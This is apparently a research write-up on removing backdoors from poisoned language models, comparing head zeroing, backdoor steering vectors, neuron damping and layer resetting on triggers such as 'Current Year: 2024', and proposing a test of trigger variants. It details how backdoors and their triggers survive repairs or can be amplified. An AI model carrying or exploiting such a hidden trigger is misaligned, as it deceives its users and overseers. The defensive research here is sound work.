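1. Run the backdoored model on prompts with the trigger, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on clean prompts, replace one head's output with that average, and measure how much more likely the backdoor answer becomes.
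3. Rank the heads by this increase, set the outputs of the top heads to zero, and test the trigger again.

With ā_ij for the average output of head j in layer i on triggered prompts, and y_b for the backdoor answer, the score is:

score(i, j) = average over clean prompts x of [P(y_b | x, head ij set to ā_ij) − P(y_b | x)]

If the replacement raises the probability of the assistant giving its fixed refusal to a clean prompt from 1% to 6%, the head scores 0.05 on that prompt. Yu and colleagues report that zeroing about 3% of the heads can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) by around 90%.

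Their other method adds up the averages ā_ij of the top heads to make a "backdoor vector" v. They then add a multiple of it to the activation h at a single layer:

h′ = h + λv

*SafeSeek* (2026) summarizes the method as strengthening the backdoor with a positive λ and suppressing it with a negative λ. Yu and colleagues found that one such change could raise the attack success rate to nearly 100% on prompts without the trigger, or lower it to 0.39% on prompts with the trigger.

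They reason that averaging over many prompts removes the effects of individual texts and leaves only the backdoor. But the average also keeps whatever the prompts share, such as the chat format, and subtracting that could disturb ordinary processing. Using the difference between the averages for triggered and clean prompts, as Abad and colleagues did with image classifiers, would remove most of the shared part.

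### Counting reworded refusals

The 2026 re-test repeated both edits on the refusal backdoor. The table compares the original ASR after zeroing heads with the re-test's results on prompts the models had not seen in training.

| Heads zeroed | Qwen, original | Qwen, re-test | Llama, original | Llama, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 88% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 82% | 85% | 98% | 98% |
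| 32 | 91% | 74% | 70% | 65% |

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so 32 is about 3% of them. Zeroing that many lowered the original attack success rate by about 30 percentage points on Llama and 9 on Qwen. The reduction of around 90% presumably comes from one of the paper's other backdoors.

On Llama, the 30-point drop shrank to 1% when the researcher judged whole answers instead of searching for the fixed sentence. The backdoor still succeeded about 99% of the time. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model had replaced "I am sorry" with a variation of "We are sorry", and the string search had counted these as successful removals. On Qwen, zeroing more heads restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

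Zeroing heads also made both models give fewer good answers to questions without the trigger and begin to refuse harmless requests. On Qwen, this harm started with two zeroed heads. In both models, it appeared at or before the point where the backdoor began to weaken, so the researcher found no setting that weakened the backdoor without this harm. He cautions that larger models may behave differently. Zero may also be an unusual output for a head, which could disrupt later layers, so he suggests trying the head's average output instead.

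The backdoor vector did better, though much less well than the ASR suggested. The behavioural ASR described earlier, which is based on the share of good answers, gives these results:

| | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in ASR | 95% | 75% |
| Good answers expected | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Good answers with the vector subtracted at the best layer | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| Reduction in behavioural ASR | 46% | 28% |

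The best layer also depended on the measure. On Llama, subtracting the vector at layer 20 gave the lowest ASR, but subtracting it at layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. Only about 3% of the answers at layer 20 must therefore have been good, which means a behavioural ASR of roughly 95%. At layer 20, 69.5% of the answers were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that."

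The published results for ordinary questions cover only the zeroed heads, so the vector's effect on answers to those questions is unknown. The researcher tested both edits with only the exact trigger, although the backdoor in his model also fired on related inputs.

### Damping neurons

Researchers disagree about which parts of a model matter most to a backdoor. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) pointed to the feed-forward layers, and Li and colleagues' pruning method edits neurons in those layers.

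The method starts with the mostly garbled strings from their automated search, which make a backdoored model comply with harmful requests. For each neuron, it compares the average activation on harmful requests with these strings, A_trig, with the average on harmless and harmful requests without them, A_normal. It selects a neuron with positive activations if the increase is large in both absolute and relative terms:

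A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > κ

On Llama-2-7B, the thresholds were η = 1 and κ = 0.25. A neuron whose average activation rose from 2 to 3.5 would pass both, because it increased by 1.5, or 75%. In some parts of the layer, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign. It then weakens the selected neurons by multiplying their weights by 0.1. It selected about 0.1% of the neurons.

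The table gives the results for models with the trigger "Current year: 2024", tested on 712 harmful requests.

| Model | Exact trigger before | Exact trigger after | Search-found strings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 87% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 37% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 0.7% | 1.3% |

The edit worked less well on some other backdoors. On Llama-2, "Discussing OpenAI" still worked 16% of the time, compared with 88% before.

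Before the edit, the trigger fragments "Current year:" and "2024" both worked on Llama-2. Li and colleagues did not test them again afterward, so we don't know whether they still work. Some indirect evidence suggests they don't. According to the paper, the defender selected the neurons using only the strings found by search, yet the exact trigger also stopped working. If such different inputs depend on the same neurons, a fragment of the exact trigger probably does too.

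The edit may instead have made the models more likely to refuse any harmful request. Compliance rates for harmful requests without a trigger would help settle this, but Li and colleagues don't report them. Another check would be to make the same edit in a clean model and see whether it also blocks ordinary jailbreak strings, which get a model to comply without any backdoor.

The edits usually had little effect on normal abilities. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, the average fell from 6.38 to 6.19 for Llama-2 and from 8.23 to 7.41 for Qwen2.5. The strength of the edit also mattered a great deal. The next table shows the results for two models with the "Discussing OpenAI" trigger when Li and colleagues multiplied the selected weights by different factors.

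| Factor | Llama-3.1 ASR | Llama-3.1 coding problems solved | Qwen3 ASR | Qwen3 coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no edit) | 87% | 49% | 78% | 81% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 49% | 42% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 48% | 5% | 79% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Fully removing the neurons destroyed the models' ability to write code, even though these neurons make up a small share of the network. They must therefore also be involved in ordinary coding, so a low attack success rate (ASR) after full removal is partly a result of this damage.

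### Resetting and retraining layers

Sivapiromrat and colleagues tried to repair the models they had trained on "James Bond" and two similar phrases. They compared the poisoned model's weights with those of a clean one and found the largest differences in the embeddings and the feed-forward layers, especially the early ones. They then reset chosen parts to their pretrained values and retrained them for ten epochs on the same data without the poisoned examples.

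| Part reset and retrained | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Embeddings only | 87% | 89% | 95% |
| Later feed-forward layers | 49% | 56% | 36% |
| Earlier feed-forward layers | 34% | 32% | 30% |
| All feed-forward layers | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Whole model | 23% | 21% | 24% |

The models give the attacker's label about 20% of the time by mistake, so the backdoor is nearly gone in the last two rows. If we treat the whole-model result as the floor, retraining the earlier layers left 18% of the trigger's effect on Llama, and retraining the later layers left 39%.

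Sivapiromrat and colleagues conclude that early layers matter more for encoding the triggers, but the two sets of layers they compared overlap. On Llama, the earlier set was layers 0 to 20 and the later set was layers 7 to 27, so the sets differ only in the first seven and last seven layers. The result does suggest that something in the first seven matters.

This repair retrains all the feed-forward layers, which changes 66% of Llama's parameters. The defender also needs the original pretrained model and a clean copy of the training data.

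The success rates are averages over the full trigger phrases used in training. Before the repair, "James" alone often worked too, as did the phrase with 20 tokens between its words. Sivapiromrat and colleagues did not repeat either test after the repair. Their half-repaired models, in which the full phrases still have some effect, would be good ones to test for variants that survive the repair better than the original phrase.

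The 2026 code-model preprint tested a less demanding repair. Its backdoors were in LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the base model unchanged. Each adapter had 80 groups of weights, four in each of 20 layers. The researchers ranked the groups by how much they differed from those in an adapter trained on clean data, then reset those that differed most. The table shows how often three exact trigger comments still produced a malicious line.

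| Groups reset | Security comment | Performance comment | Type-checking comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 93.5% | 91% |
| 5 | 50% | 87.5% | 65% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Resetting ten groups also lowered the false trigger rate from 2% to 0%, and the model still predicted clean code equally well. But the defender needs a clean adapter for comparison, and someone who has only downloaded the poisoned one won't have that.

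Backdoors triggered by changes in code structure disappeared after the researchers reset five groups, and the preprint describes them as more fragile than the comment backdoors. But their success rates were only 25% to 36% to begin with. When the researchers instead removed whole layers of the adapter, the success rates of the structural backdoors reached zero after five layers and those of the comment backdoors after ten, which the preprint presents as further evidence of fragility. However, each comment backdoor's success rate had already fallen below 5% after one to four layers.

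The preprint reports no results for paraphrased comments after the repair, although they had triggered the backdoor in some of its models before it. The models with five groups reset would be the most useful to test, because the security comment lost nearly half its effect in them and a test could show whether its paraphrase lost more or less.

### Recognising the trigger and producing the behaviour

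To refuse after "Current Year: 2024", the assistant has to detect something about the phrase and turn that into a refusal. An edit can interfere with either step, and its effect on variants of the phrase should depend on which one.

Suppose one part of the assistant detects the label "Current Year:" and another detects the number "2024". Each adds 4 to an internal signal r when its text is present. A shared step of strength g then turns r into a refusal, using the formula from the previous section.

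The table compares removing the part that recognises the label with halving the shared step from g = 1 to g = 0.5.

| Edit | No trigger | "Current Year: 2024" | "Current Year: 2023" | "It is now 2024" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Remove label recognition | 2% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| Halve the shared step | 2% | 50% | 12% | 12% |

Both edits lower the exact trigger's success rate to 50%, so they look the same on the usual test. But after the first edit, "It is now 2024" works as well as before, because it reaches the shared step through the number. The second edit weakens every variant.

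For language models, there is only indirect evidence that variants of a trigger can work through different parts of the model. In the code-model preprint, each of the three comment triggers depended on a different set of 11 to 13 layers, with the most variation in the middle of the network. Removing up to 16 of the strongest directions of change from single weight matrices had no measurable effect on the backdoors. One matrix can therefore lose much of the change that poisoning made to it while other parts of the model keep the backdoor working. But the three comments were separately trained triggers with different outputs, and nobody has shown that a comment and its paraphrase use different layers.

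There is better evidence for a shared step. The backdoor vector produced the refusal on prompts with no trigger, so this internal state is enough to cause the behaviour. Damping neurons chosen with garbled strings also disabled the exact trigger. After that edit, Li and colleagues found that the model's internal states for harmful requests with and without the trigger still differed in the middle layers but were similar in the last ones. The edited models still seem to detect the trigger, but it no longer changes their behaviour.

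An edit can also come too late in the network to remove the behaviour. Subtracting the vector at layer 20 of Llama mostly changed the wording of the refusal, while subtracting it at layer 11 more often restored a useful answer. This may be because the refusal is already determined by layer 20 and only its wording can still change.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a similar problem in a backdoor that switches the output to French. Some late features score highly for their contribution to French output because they help the model produce French words, but changing them does not control the backdoor. A defender who relies on such a score alone could therefore edit parts that only affect the wording.

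Editing the shared step may also do more harm to clean answers, because the model may use that step for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that in the Gaperon models, whose triggers switch the output language, the heads that respond to the trigger overlapped considerably with those that normally encode the output language. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either, was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two sets of ten heads with that overlap would share about three to six. Zeroing such heads could suppress every variant of the trigger but also make the model worse at answering in the language the user wants.

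It is unclear whether the heads that score highly in Yu and colleagues' work signal that the trigger is present or start the refusal. Repeating the scoring with "It is now 2024" in place of the exact trigger would help. If the same heads scored highest, the two inputs probably act through the same mechanism, and zeroing those heads should weaken the refusal in both cases.

Yu and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using the activations at one layer. These were 90% to 100% accurate from layer 1 onwards, and after layer 17 a classifier trained on one layer also worked on the others. Running variants of the trigger through the same classifiers could show at which layer their activations start to resemble the trigger's. A paraphrase that only the late classifiers detect would have reached the same internal state as the trigger despite different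 early activations. But a classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so this would only suggest which layers to edit.

### The missing experiment

Testing these predictions directly would require one set of backdoored models, a fixed list of variants and several edits. The refusal backdoor is convenient because the re-test already provides a way to score it. The list could contain "Current Year: 2024", eight variants of it (including fragments, misspellings, paraphrases and other years), two unrelated strings of similar length, and prompts with nothing added.

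The tester would put each of these 12 inputs into the same 256 new questions, before any edit and after each of four edits: zeroing heads, subtracting the vector, damping neurons and resetting layers. Each edit needs at least three strengths, including one that leaves the exact trigger working about half the time. If an edit disables the exact trigger and all its variants, nobody can tell whether the variants stopped working first. With three strengths per edit, there would be 13 versions of each model, including the unedited one, and about 40,000 answers per model, roughly 11 times as many as the re-test's judge classified for zeroed heads.

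The judge should classify every answer as good, strange, wrong or refused, including the answers to clean questions. The tester could then compare edits at settings that weaken the exact trigger equally. If a paraphrase keeps its full effect after one edit and loses most of it after another, the first edit probably interfered with recognition of the trigger and the second with the behaviour. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads, or damping random neurons, would show how much of the change comes from general damage. The tester should repeat the experiment on several models trained with different random seeds, since a variant of the trigger may act through different parts of each model.
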